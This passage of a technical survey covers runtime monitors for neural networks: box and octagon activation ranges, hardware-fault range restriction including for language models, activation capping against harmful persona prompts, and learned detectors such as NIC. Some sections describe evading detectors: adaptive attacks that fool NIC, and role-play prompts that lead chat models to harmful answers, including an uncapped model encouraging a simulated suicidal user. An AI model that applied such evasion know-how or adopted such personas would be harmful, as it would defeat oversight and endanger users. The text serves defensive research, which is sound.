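| 2 | (0, 1), (1, 7) | 0 to 1 | 1 to 7 |

The input (3, 0) produces the hidden vector (3, 3), and the network predicts class 1. Both coordinates are above the ranges recorded from class 1 inputs, so the monitor rejects the prediction, even though it isn't obviously wrong.

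The input (1.5, −0.5) produces (2, 1), and the network again predicts class 1. This time the monitor accepts the prediction, because 2 is within the range for N11 and 1 is within the range for N12. But no recorded input of class 1 produced both maximum values at once. The box includes this corner only because it is built from a separate range for each neuron.

### Tests with missing classes

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor by withholding classes from the training data. For a dataset with n classes, they trained networks on the first two classes, the first three, and so on up to the first n − 1. They built a monitor for each network from the same training data, then ran it on test images from all n classes. With five known digits, for example, half of the digits in the test were absent from the data used to train the network and build the monitor.

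The experiments used four image datasets: the handwritten digits of MNIST; Fashion-MNIST, which has ten kinds of clothing in the same format; the colour photographs of CIFAR-10; and images of 43 types of German traffic sign. A warning counted as correct if the network's prediction was wrong, and as a false alarm if the prediction was right. Wrong predictions included those for every image from a withheld class, which the network had no way to label correctly, and those for misclassified images from the known classes.

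One rival method used the network's own confidence. Classifiers commonly end with softmax, a function that turns the output scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The method treats the largest of these as a probability and rejects the prediction if it falls below a threshold. Henzinger and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. The method did poorly when there were few known classes, even after they raised the thresholds to account for this. A plot for Fashion-MNIST with three known classes and one unknown class shows why. The network had not been trained to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, and it tended to give images of the unknown kind of clothing almost all of the probability for a single known class, just as it did for familiar images.

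They also compared boxes with the Boolean monitors of Cheng and colleagues, which store lists of which neurons are on or off. The Boolean monitor worked on a layer of 40 neurons, but building it for a layer of 84 used up the memory on a machine with 8 GB. On MNIST, it took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the 10,000 test images at one layer. The paper gives 8 seconds and 2 seconds for boxes at four layers. The 8 seconds apparently doesn't include clustering, because a separate table lists 159 seconds for clustering on MNIST and 7.6 seconds for creating the boxes. With clustering, boxes take longer to build than the Boolean monitor, but they are faster to use and still work on larger layers.

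Monitoring several layers helped most when the network had been trained on few classes. On MNIST, the last hidden layer was precise enough by itself when training covered most of the digits, but no single layer matched the combination of three when training covered only a few.

Traffic signs were harder because each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, compared with about 6,000 per digit in MNIST, and the boxes were too tight for normal test images. Henzinger and colleagues therefore used fewer, coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10% after building it. An enlarged box covers the values recorded in the runs plus a margin that someone has to choose. A larger margin prevents false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. For MNIST with five known digits, they found that enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to eliminate false alarms. They calculated this from the images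 that had fallen outside the boxes, so a user with a new dataset would need to set aside some normal inputs to choose a margin the same way.

Tight boxes inevitably cause some false alarms, because a single unusually large activation is enough to reject an input, and the chance of one occurring grows with the number of neurons. Henzinger and colleagues argue that false alarms stop once the boxes are built from enough data that no further normal input would enlarge them, but that is a strong condition.

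### Empty corners

The main weakness of a box, which Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can contain vectors unlike any in the recorded runs. A vector inside the box may therefore belong to another class or to no known class, although any vector outside it certainly differs from every recorded vector in at least one coordinate. In the example, (2, 1) is inside the box but unlike the recorded vectors, and each additional neuron gives the box more corners like it.

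Their main remedy is to cluster the vectors of each class and give each cluster its own box. Splitting the three vectors of class 1 into the clusters {(1, 0), (1, 1)} and {(2, 0)} produces two small boxes that no longer contain (2, 1). These boxes also exclude (1.5, 0), although it lies halfway between two recorded vectors. With too many clusters, each box covers only a few training examples, and the monitor rejects nearly everything else.

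Another remedy is to relate the neurons to each other. An octagon is a box with additional bounds on the sum and difference of every pair of coordinates:

$$a_i \le x_i \le b_i, \qquad c_{ij} \le x_i + x_j \le d_{ij}, \qquad e_{ij} \le x_i - x_j \le f_{ij}$$

In the example, N11 + N12 is 1, 2 and 2 on the three recorded vectors, so the octagon requires the sum to be between 1 and 2. The sum is 3 at (2, 1), so the octagon excludes that corner. It still includes (1.5, 0). The octagon describes the data better than either version of the boxes.

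The number of bounds in an octagon grows with the square of the number of neurons, so an octagon over 40 neurons has 3,200 bounds, whereas a box has 80. In the MNIST test, boxes at four layers detected more wrong predictions than octagons at one layer and raised fewer false alarms. They took 2 seconds, compared with 121 for octagons. In this test, adding three more layers therefore worked better than adding bounds on pairs of neurons within one layer, and took less computation. The test doesn't show that boxes describe a layer better, because the octagons covered only one layer. At the same layer, an octagon always lies inside the corresponding box, so it must reject everything that the box rejects and may reject more. Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls, which did badly because a ball has the same radius in every direction while neurons have very different ranges.

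In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) kept the boxes and looked for a better way to choose the clusters. Henzinger and colleagues had left the clustering parameter to the user, without studying how it affects the monitor. To measure how much of a large box is empty, Wu and colleagues put one box around all m recorded vectors of a class and divide each side into m equal parts, which cuts the box into small cells. They then cluster the vectors, put a smaller box around each cluster, and calculate the clustering coverage, which is the share of the cells that the smaller boxes touch.

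Their example has five vectors in two dimensions. The vectors (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0) have a small first coordinate, and (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2) have a small second coordinate. A single box around all five extends from 0.1 to 1.0 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the second, and is divided into 5 × 5 = 25 cells. Putting the first three vectors in one cluster and the last two in another gives two smaller boxes that touch 4 and 3 of these cells, so the coverage is 7/25, or 28%. A user can calculate the coverage for several clustering parameters before running the monitor to see when further splitting removes little additional space.

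Wu and colleagues also use the misclassified inputs that Henzinger and colleagues discard. They build one set of boxes from correct predictions and another from incorrect ones. The monitor accepts a vector that is only in a box of correct predictions, reports "uncertain" if the vector is in boxes of both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. A large overlap between the two sets may mean that the boxes are too coarse, and smaller clusters should then help. If the overlap persists, the layer probably mixes correct and incorrect cases too thoroughly for any choice of boxes to separate them. The boxes of incorrect predictions help with an empty corner only if the network has already made recorded mistakes there.

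Henzinger and colleagues respond to this weakness by pointing out that a detector only needs its warnings to be meaningful, and that a user can run another detector in parallel to check the inputs that the boxes accept. A new kind of input also has to fall inside a box of the class that the network predicts, which is harder than falling inside any box. This is a reasonable defence of boxes as a first check that takes little compute. But when they combined boxes with softmax thresholds, they found no combination that did better, so the second detector would have to be something other than softmax thresholds. A user shouldn't treat acceptance by the monitor as evidence that an input is familiar.

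### Keeping activations within their range

A monitor only reports that an activation is out of range. One can also bring the activation back into range, which makes sense when a hardware error probably caused the value.

Computers store numbers as bits, and a stray particle or an electrical disturbance can flip one of them. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) observe in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* that networks usually tolerate small errors in their activations, and that in most network operations, larger input errors produce larger output errors. So the dangerous bit flips are mostly those that turn an ordinary activation into an enormous one. If a program reduces the enormous value to the highest normal value, the remaining error may be small enough for the network to still give the right answer.

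The tool Ranger first runs the network on a sample of the training data, 20% in the experiments, and records the lowest and highest activation at each layer that applies an activation function. It then adds an operation that replaces any value outside these bounds with the nearest bound. All neurons in a layer share one pair of bounds, so the ranges are much looser than those of a box monitor.

Ranger also applies a layer's bounds to some of the steps that follow it. Suppose a ReLU layer has an upper bound of 10, the next step keeps the largest of several activations, and a fault in that step changes the result from 2 to 1,026. The largest of several numbers that are at most 10 is also at most 10, so Ranger applies the bound again and reduces the result to 10. Without this repeated bound, if the next one came only after a later layer and was 1,000, Ranger would reduce the value only to 1,000.

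Chen and colleagues tested Ranger by flipping random bits during thousands of runs of six image classifiers and two networks that steer cars. For each network, they chose ten inputs that it handled correctly without a fault. They counted an output as corrupted if the fault changed a classifier's answer to a wrong class or moved a steering network's angle by more than a threshold. They tried thresholds from 15 to 120 degrees.

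| Networks | Corrupted outputs without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers, on average | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% |

The paper's summary gives a fall from 23.76% to 2.49% for the steering networks, which is better than the average of the two rows in the table. The summary seems to use a second version of Dave, which Chen and colleagues retrained to output degrees because the original calculated its angle in radians with a function that is very sensitive to small errors. All these figures exclude faults in the last layer, which is a tiny part of most networks. Limiting the range doesn't help there because the last layer directly determines the answer.

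When there were no faults, Ranger didn't reduce the accuracy of any of the eight networks, and it added only about 0.5% to the computation. In VGG16, a large image classifier, only 5 of 50,000 validation images produced an activation beyond its bound. This is partly because the bounds are loose. A neuron that normally stays below 1 can rise to 40 without exceeding its bound if another neuron in the same layer has reached 40. The looseness hardly matters for errors that multiply a value by billions.

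Tighter bounds catch more faults but also cut off normal activations. In the retrained Dave network, Chen and colleagues lowered the bound from the highest recorded value to the 99.9th percentile, which only one in a thousand recorded activations exceeds. The share of faults that caused a steering error of more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. In fault-free runs, the average error rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, rose by 41%, from 6.07 to 8.57, though Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal. The largest activations evidently matter for some road scenes, and the designer of a steering system would care about those scenes.

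In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) later questioned whether the bound is the right replacement value, and compared several replacements on three image classifiers. They distinguished faults in a temporary activation from faults in a stored weight, which are worse because one wrong weight can distort many activations. Replacing every out-of-range activation with zero reduced corrupted outputs to about 1% or less for both kinds of fault. Ranger's method was much weaker against weight faults, especially in the two networks with fewer layers.

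Zero is often closer than the upper bound to the correct value of an out-of-range activation. The most damaging bit flip changes the leading bit of the exponent, the part of a stored number that determines its scale. This bit is normally 0 in a small number, so an extremely large activation was probably small before the flip. Replacing it with the upper bound sets a neuron that should be near zero to its maximum.

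Chen and colleagues had tried replacing out-of-range values with zero on VGG16, but rejected it because the network misclassified three of five images. Five validation images also exceeded a bound without any fault, so these were probably the same images. If so, using zero made three of 50,000 predictions wrong. Geissler and colleagues avoided this problem by confirming that none of their fault-free test images crossed a bound. Whether to use zero therefore depends on whether out-of-range values come mainly from faults or from unusual but genuine inputs.

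They also measured how well the ranges detect faults. When a fault changed the prediction, an activation went out of range in about 99% or more of cases. An out-of-range activation, or alarm, was a less reliable sign that the prediction had changed. For faults in VGG-16's activations, about 18% of the alarms that the paper scored came from faults that left the prediction unchanged.

### Hardware faults in language models

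In *RangeGuard* (2026), Ko, Yeon and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of two Llama models and an image classifier. The language models began to fail at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than the classifier did. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, one flipped bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReaLM* that the effect of an error depends greatly on where it occurs. The most sensitive parts of the two language models they tested were those whose results go into a normalisation step, which rescales a hidden vector according to the overall size of its coordinates. One enormous coordinate distorts this scale and so changes all the others. They use checksums (extra sums that reveal when a matrix multiplication has gone wrong) instead of range limits, and repeat the calculation only when the errors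 are large or frequent enough to matter.

RangeGuard, by Ko and colleagues, uses ranges differently from Ranger. When the computer writes a number to memory, RangeGuard finds which of a fixed set of intervals contains it and stores a few additional bits that protect the record of that interval. When the computer reads the number back, RangeGuard checks whether it is still in the same interval. If it isn't, RangeGuard recovers the correct interval and substitutes a representative value from it. RangeGuard doesn't correct errors that leave a number within its interval, so it can use the additional bits for the harmful ones.

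Without protection, one flipped bit in a critical place could significantly reduce the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and most runs failed completely once one bit in a billion was wrong. With RangeGuard, the model remained accurate up to one wrong bit in a million and lost only a little accuracy at one in 100,000. RangeGuard's range applies to each stored number rather than each neuron, so a small activation that becomes moderately large counts as an error even if the neuron often takes moderately large values, whereas Ranger's profiled bounds would miss it. But RangeGuard can't detect whether a value was already unusual when the computer first wrote it, so it can't be used to identify unfamiliar inputs.

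### A lower bound along one direction

A range can also apply to a combination of neurons. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set a lower bound on one weighted sum of the coordinates of a language model's hidden vector to prevent harmful behaviour. They call the method activation capping, although their version sets a minimum.

Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, but users can persuade a model to play other characters, some of which comply with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden vectors that separates the assistant from other characters. They instructed a model to play each of 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, while answering 240 questions. They averaged the hidden vectors for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary answers to those questions. They then subtracted the average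 of the fully played roles from the ordinary average to get a direction v, the Assistant Axis.

The projection ⟨h, v⟩ of a hidden vector h measures how far it lies along this direction. Capping changes h according to

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where τ is the floor and v has length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The method leaves every direction perpendicular to v alone.

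Lu and colleagues chose τ using the projections from recorded answers, both ordinary and role-play. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and chose the 25th because it gave the best compromise between preventing harm and preserving ability. The researchers want the projection to be at least τ, and the program makes this true by changing the activations. The condition isn't a likely invariant in Daikon's sense, because about a quarter of the recorded projections lie below τ.

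Capping one layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped neighbouring layers together, 8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested both models on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful character and then ask for something harmful. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

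That reduction is relative. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time across the models in the study, so a 60% reduction would still leave at least a quarter of them successful. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, which probably makes the reported figures somewhat optimistic. They then tested the chosen settings on a few long conversations. In one, an uncapped Llama model encouraged a simulated user expressing suicidal thoughts. When they replayed the user's messages with capping, the model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

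Like boxes, a single projection can't distinguish everything that matters. Qwen was at a similar distance from the assistant persona when it played an angel as when it played a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A floor on the projection high enough to exclude the demon would also exclude the angel, and it wouldn't prevent harmful answers given in the assistant's normal manner.

The floor also depends on the language of the recorded answers. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated the average hidden vector of Qwen's ordinary answers in each of 31 languages and compared it with the English floor. Only the English average was above the floor. In the other 30 languages, capping would change the model's ordinary state even when nobody had asked it to play a role, and the change would generally be largest in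 languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues didn't measure how the answers would change, so it isn't known whether capping makes them worse.

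## Learned boundaries instead of fixed formulas

A user who picks a template fixes the shape of the invariant before recording any runs. This often works for program variables, because programmers have bounds and equalities in mind when they write code. But nobody designed the values in a hidden layer, so we have little reason to expect the activations of normal inputs to fill a box, and the empty corners of boxes suggest that they don't.

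In *NIC*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) replace fixed formulas with a second model that learns from normal inputs what normal activations look like. They argue that nobody can state a network's invariants precisely because nobody can interpret its internal values. Most random images are not realistic, and the realistic ones cluster in small parts of the space of possible images, so a boundary around them probably has to be curved.

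### Learning from one class

An ordinary classifier learns from examples of every class it must distinguish. The developers of an attack detector can't supply such examples, because they don't know what the next attack will look like. One-class classification needs examples of only one class, here the normal inputs, and learns the boundary of that class.

Ma and colleagues use a standard algorithm for this, the one-class support vector machine. In its most common version, it scores a vector h by its similarity to the recorded vectors hᵢ:

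$$s(h) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp(-\gamma \lVert h - h_i \rVert^2)$$

A recorded vector adds its full weight αᵢ to the score when h is identical to it, and almost nothing when h is far away. Training determines the weights, and the user chooses γ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The algorithm accepts h if the score reaches a threshold. The resulting boundary can curve and can enclose several separate regions.

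In the small network with two inputs, the recorded hidden vectors of class 1 were (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Suppose γ is 1 and, for simplicity, every weight is 1. The recorded vectors score 1.74, 1.50 and 1.50, so a threshold equal to the lowest score accepts all three. The vector (1.5, 0), halfway between two recorded vectors, scores 1.84 and is inside the boundary. The empty corner (2, 1), which the box included, scores 0.87 and is outside. But the result depends on γ. If γ is 100, each recorded vector scores about 1 and (1.5, 0) scores almost zero, so the boundary shrinks to little more than the three recorded vectors.

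### Value invariants and provenance invariants

NIC detects adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually only slightly, to make a network misclassify them. Ma and colleagues compare them to attacks on ordinary software. Some software attacks corrupt a program's data, and others hijack its control flow, making it execute instructions in an order the programmer never intended. Similarly, an attack on a network can push a layer's activations to unusual values, or make the active neurons of one layer turn on neurons in the next layer that they don't normally turn on.

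To detect unusual values, NIC trains a one-class support vector machine on the activations of each hidden layer. Ma and colleagues call this model the layer's value invariant. It returns a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a new input's activations fit those of normal inputs.

A provenance invariant models how one layer's activations lead to the next. Ideally, it would learn from all the activations of both layers, but one layer in the networks Ma and colleagues tested had 802,816 neurons, so they attach a small classifier to each layer. They freeze the network up to that layer and train only a new softmax output, which predicts the final class from the layer's activations. The provenance invariant is a one-class model of the predictions from two neighbouring layers, taken together.

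They illustrate this with a network that distinguishes birds, bats and dogs. At an early layer, the small classifier might predict "bat" for a picture of a bird, and the next layer's classifier might correct this to "bird". This can happen with normal pictures, since both animals have wings, but a change from "dog" to "bird" would be suspicious.

A network with R hidden layers needs R value invariants and R − 1 provenance invariants, and another one-class support vector machine combines their scores into a decision. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes this collection of models as slow to train and run. Ma and colleagues measured a more modest run-time overhead of 3% to 9% for networks on small images and 18% to 28% for networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. NIC reuses activations the network already computes, and most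 of its checks can run in parallel.

### Detection rates in 2019

Ma and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers against 11 kinds of attack, with 100 altered images for each attack on each network. They had trained NIC only on normal images.

| Images | Altered images detected | Normal images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 2.5% to 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% to 100% | 3.8% to 4.2% |
| ImageNet | 89% to 100% | 7.2% to 15.9% |

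These detection rates were impressive at the time, but the false alarms on ImageNet are a serious problem. At the worst rate, NIC rejects almost one in six normal photographs, so if attacks are rare, nearly all of its warnings would be false.

The two kinds of invariant are better at detecting different attacks. One attack on CIFAR-10 changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. Value invariants alone detected all of these images, and provenance invariants alone detected 52%. Provenance invariants did better on a face-recognition network that attackers had partly retrained to identify anyone with a certain patch on their photograph as the actor A.J. Buckley. They detected every such photograph, while value invariants detected 46%. For one of these photographs, of the actor Mark Pellegrino, the small classifier at layer 17 gave Pellegrino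 a probability of 87%, but the one at layer 18 gave Buckley 93%.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the boundary needs to be curved by replacing it with simpler ones on one MNIST network. For the attack that changes every pixel, a straight boundary detected 22% of the altered images, a polynomial boundary 89%, and the original curved boundary 100%. The straight boundary detected fewer than half of the altered images in 14 of 15 attack settings.

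This is the most direct evidence for learning a curved boundary, but it is incomplete because Ma and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for the comparison. A detector can catch more attacks simply by rejecting more inputs overall. A method that uses the five nearest recorded vectors can also follow a curved shape, yet it detected only 14% of the images. The ability to follow a curve is therefore not enough, and the choice of algorithm matters a great deal.

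### Attacks on a known detector

The attackers in these tests knew everything about the network but nothing about NIC. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, distinguish such attackers from those who know the type of detector and those who also know its architecture, training data and output. A learned detector is itself a classifier, so a fully informed attacker can search for an input that fools both the network and the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues recount that an earlier study led by Nicholas Carlini broke all ten detectors it examined by giving the attacks new objectives.

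Ma and colleagues ran an attack of this kind on NIC. They expected a single fixed detector to be vulnerable, so they trained several, each on activations that were randomly scaled and then rounded. NIC chooses among these detectors at random when it runs. In the test, it used three and took a majority vote. Rounding makes the attack harder because it removes the gradient, which the attacker uses to find small changes that would help.

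The attack searched for a misclassified image close to the original in pixels, in activations at every hidden layer and in the small classifiers' predictions. Its success depended on a constant that balances the size of the change against the chance of fooling the network. The attack always failed when Ma and colleagues kept this constant within a range used in earlier work, but it succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they removed that limit. The failures are poor evidence that NIC is robust, since a real attacker can choose any constant.

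NIC did slow the attack. Creating an altered image on a desktop computer took about one second without a detector, seven minutes with one detector and 20 minutes with three. That is not much of an obstacle for a determined attacker. A better argument for NIC is that many of the altered images were no longer recognisable to a person, so they wouldn't get past human inspection. On MNIST, the average change was about 1.4 times as large as in a similar attack on a rival detector.

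These figures describe one attack, which Ma and colleagues devised against their own detector. They cite research showing that attackers can approximate missing gradients, but their attack used a random search to find a starting image that NIC would accept. An attack that approximated the gradients might succeed with smaller changes.

### An angle and a range of lengths

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, use a boundary with a fixed shape whose position and size come from the data. They want to describe where a model represents a concept, such as stripes in a picture, and not to detect attacks. They collect the hidden vectors of inputs that contain the concept and enclose them in a capsule:

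$$C = \left\{ h : 1 - \frac{\langle h, a\rangle}{\lVert h \rVert} \le s,\ \ n_{low} \le \lVert h \rVert \le n_{high} \right\}$$

Here a is an axis of length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length, or norm, of the hidden vector h. The expression on the left is 0 when h points along the axis, 1 when h is at right angles to the axis and 2 when h points the opposite way. A capsule therefore contains every vector whose direction is within some angle of the axis and whose length is within some range.

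Fitting a capsule needs no training. Tang and colleagues rescale every recorded vector to length 1, average the results, and rescale the average to get the axis. The limit s is the largest distance of any recorded vector from the axis, and the band extends from the shortest vector to the longest. For class 1 in the small network, this gives the axis (0.97, 0.25), a limit of 0.137 and lengths from 1 to 2. The capsule includes (1.5, 0) and excludes the empty corner (2, 1), whose length is 2.24.

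Tang and colleagues fitted each capsule to 50 examples of a concept and tested it on 50 others. The 259,636 capsules, from many layers of several vision and language models, contained an average of 94.3% of their test examples. When they compared shapes on the same examples, boxes contained only 1.2%.

A region can have high coverage because it is so large that it also includes most other inputs. Tang and colleagues check for this by testing each capsule on equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept and estimating what share of the accepted inputs have it. A capsule that accepted everything would score 0.5. Concepts defined by particular words averaged 0.79 in one language model, but visual concepts averaged between 0.50 and 0.55. Capsules for visual concepts therefore usually accept almost as many pictures without the concept as with it.

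A few unusual examples also greatly affect a capsule's size. Tang and colleagues replaced the largest recorded distance from the axis with the 95th percentile and kept only the central 95% of lengths. This reduced the limit s to 71–83% of its original value, depending on the type of concept, and the band of lengths to 74–78%. Average coverage of held-back examples fell from 94.3% to 85.5%, while the average score for excluding other inputs rose only from 0.58 to 0.62. Tang and colleagues kept the extremes because they cared more about including new examples of the concept.

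### Provenance graphs

NIC's provenance invariants reduce each layer to a list of class probabilities, which discards most of the information about which neurons fed into which. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of this information by building an inference provenance graph for each input, with the active neurons as nodes and the weights between them as edges. It compares the graphs of normal and adversarial inputs to find neurons and connections that need repair. Changing activations at a single layer, without retraining, improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average.

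*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network to classify each of these graphs as normal or adversarial. The network learns from labelled examples of attacks, whereas NIC learns only from normal inputs. Its value therefore depends on whether it recognises attacks missing from its training data.

Ben Hmida and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six attacks. Three were white-box attacks, which use the classifier's weights and gradients, and three were black-box attacks, which don't. A detector trained on the white-box attacks was right 98.3% of the time on each black-box attack. A detector trained on the black-box attacks was right 100% of the time on two of the white-box attacks and 96.7% of the time on the third, where it missed 6.7% of the altered images.

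This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but the tests were probably very small. The percentages are consistent with about 30 altered and 30 normal images per attack, so 98.3% would mean one mistake in 60. A detector that misses 5% of altered images would have about a one in five chance of catching all 30. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge is relatively strong. Smaller changes might leave fainter traces.

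Ben Hmida and colleagues also report accuracy of at least 99.75% for a detector trained on all six attacks together. Although they label these results "Transfer" in the table, they explain that the results don't measure performance on unseen attacks. They haven't tested an attacker who knows about the detector, which they list as a crucial next step. This test matters because NIC's detection rates were also excellent until the attacker took NIC into account. Speed is another limitation. Extracting a graph from the CIFAR-10 classifier took 16 to 21 seconds in their measurements, although they estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds elsewhere in the paper.

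### Templates and learned boundaries compared

In the only direct comparison here, capsules, which bound the neurons together, fitted activations better than boxes, which give each neuron its own range. But a simple ball around the average vector covered about 97% of the held-out examples, slightly more than a capsule did. Most of the gain over boxes therefore came from bounding the neurons together, which doesn't require a sophisticated learned model. Ma and colleagues compared NIC with other attack detectors but not with a box monitor, so it isn't clear how much worse a box monitor would have done against the same attacks.

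Ranges are much easier to read than capsules or NIC's curved boundary. An engineer can understand "this neuron stays below 5" and see which neuron broke the rule. A capsule's angle and two lengths are readable, but its axis is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. NIC's boundary is a weighted list of recorded vectors, and a low score doesn't identify the neuron responsible. NIC can still identify the layers involved, as it did for the photograph of Mark Pellegrino.

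Properties built from templates are also easier to prove. On/off patterns and ranges are linear conditions, which suit solvers such as Marabou. A capsule's condition involves squares and square roots of activations, and NIC's involves exponentials, so the proofs described so far would not apply directly. NIC also chooses its detectors at random, so the same input may pass on one occasion and fail on another, which leaves no fixed set of accepted inputs to prove anything about.

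Ma and colleagues criticized existing proofs for covering only inputs near one given input and for assuming a particular kind of attack. This criticism was reasonable in 2019, but it is weaker now that Geng and colleagues have proved that a network's prediction holds for every input that follows a pattern, without assuming any attack.

Learned boundaries also require more choices. Recording plain ranges requires choosing the layer and the inputs, and perhaps clusters and a margin. A capsule adds the choice of percentile. NIC's developers also had to choose a one-class algorithm, its kernel (the function that measures similarity), its settings, the random transformations and a way to combine the scores. Changing only the kernel reduced detection from 100% to 22% in the experiment above. Users of NeuroTrace have to decide which activations count as active, which statistics to store for each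 node, what graph network to use and which attacks to train on. With each choice, developers can accidentally fit the detector to the test. Ma and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside 20% of each dataset for evaluating the transformations and another 20% for testing.

### When a learned boundary is an invariant

Ma and colleagues call their models invariants, but a model that returns a score needs a threshold to define a property that a run can violate. If the threshold is the lowest score of any recorded run, the property "the score is at least this threshold" holds for every recorded run, so it is a likely invariant. It is an ordinary lower bound of the kind that Daikon infers, applied to a computed variable instead of a neuron.

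A capsule also qualifies if it extends to the most extreme recorded vectors, since it then contains every vector used to fit it, but not if it is cut at the 95th percentile, which leaves some of them outside. One-class models that deliberately exclude a few training examples to get a tighter boundary don't qualify either. Such a boundary may be a better detector, but it describes only typical runs.

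The boundary should also depend only on the runs it is supposed to describe. NeuroTrace's boundary separates normal inputs from a particular set of attacks, so adding another attack to the training data could move it even if the normal runs stayed the same. It is better described as an attack classifier than as an invariant of normal inputs.

A sufficiently flexible boundary can always accept every recorded run, so it can be an invariant without being useful. With γ at 100 in the small network, the boundary accepts all three recorded vectors and almost nothing else. A range can't fit the data this closely, because it has only two constants per neuron and must include everything between them. Agreement with the recorded runs is therefore weak evidence that a flexible boundary is useful. A better test is how many normal inputs it accepts that weren't used to fit it.

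## Which equalities and linear relations hold

A single run can refute an equality between activations, so an equality that holds in thousands of runs usually has a cause. The architecture may guarantee it, or training may have produced it. With many neurons and few runs, an equality may also hold by accident. The formula looks the same in all three cases, but only an equality that training produced is evidence of what the network learned.

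### Equalities that the architecture forces

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a hidden vector that every layer updates. Before each main step, it normalises the vector to keep its coordinates at a manageable scale. One method, LayerNorm, computes

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

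where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the vector's d coordinates and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adding up the outputs gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i = \frac{\sum_i x_i - d\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} = 0$$

because dμ is the sum of the coordinates. The network then multiplies each yᵢ by a learned gain gᵢ and usually adds a learned bias bᵢ. This disguises the equality without removing it. If zᵢ is the result and no gain is zero, the sum of (zᵢ − bᵢ)/gᵢ is still zero on every input.

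RMSNorm, which the LLaMA models use, doesn't subtract the mean. It divides by the root mean square, so if m is the mean of the squared coordinates, then before the gain

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{m + \epsilon}}, \qquad \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i^2 = \frac{m}{m + \epsilon} \approx 1$$

For the vector (1, 2, 6), LayerNorm returns about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), whose entries add up to zero. RMSNorm returns about (0.27, 0.54, 1.62), whose squared entries average one.

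Other equalities come from the way a transformer combines vectors. In the attention step, each token takes in a weighted average of information from itself and other tokens. Softmax produces the weights, so they add up to one. After each step, the transformer adds the result, y, to the old hidden vector, x, to get the new vector, z. Recordings of all three will therefore satisfy z = x + y at every coordinate.

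The last layer of nearly all modern language models also creates linear relations among the output scores, or logits, a well-known property that *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) discusses. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying one hidden vector by a fixed matrix. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the hidden vector has 4,096 coordinates, any 4,097 of the logits must satisfy an exact linear relation. This relation exists whatever the model learns, though training determines its coefficients.

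Daikon would find z = x + y but miss most of the others. Its linear template covers three variables, but LayerNorm's sum runs over thousands and RMSNorm's equality involves squares. A user could supply the sum as an extra variable, but would then need to allow for rounding, because thousands of 16-bit numbers rarely add up to exactly zero and a strict test would reject a true equality.

All these relations also hold in an untrained network with random weights. One can therefore identify them by running the same inference on an untrained copy of the network, and discard whatever also holds there. For the logits, one has to compare the number of relations, since the coefficients will differ. The forced equalities can still help to check a recording. If LayerNorm's outputs don't add up to zero before the gain is applied, the program has probably recorded the wrong values, or the hardware has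 made an error.

### Massive activations

Training rarely makes two activations exactly equal, but it can make one activation nearly constant. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a striking case. It calls an activation massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median absolute value across all tokens and coordinates at that layer.

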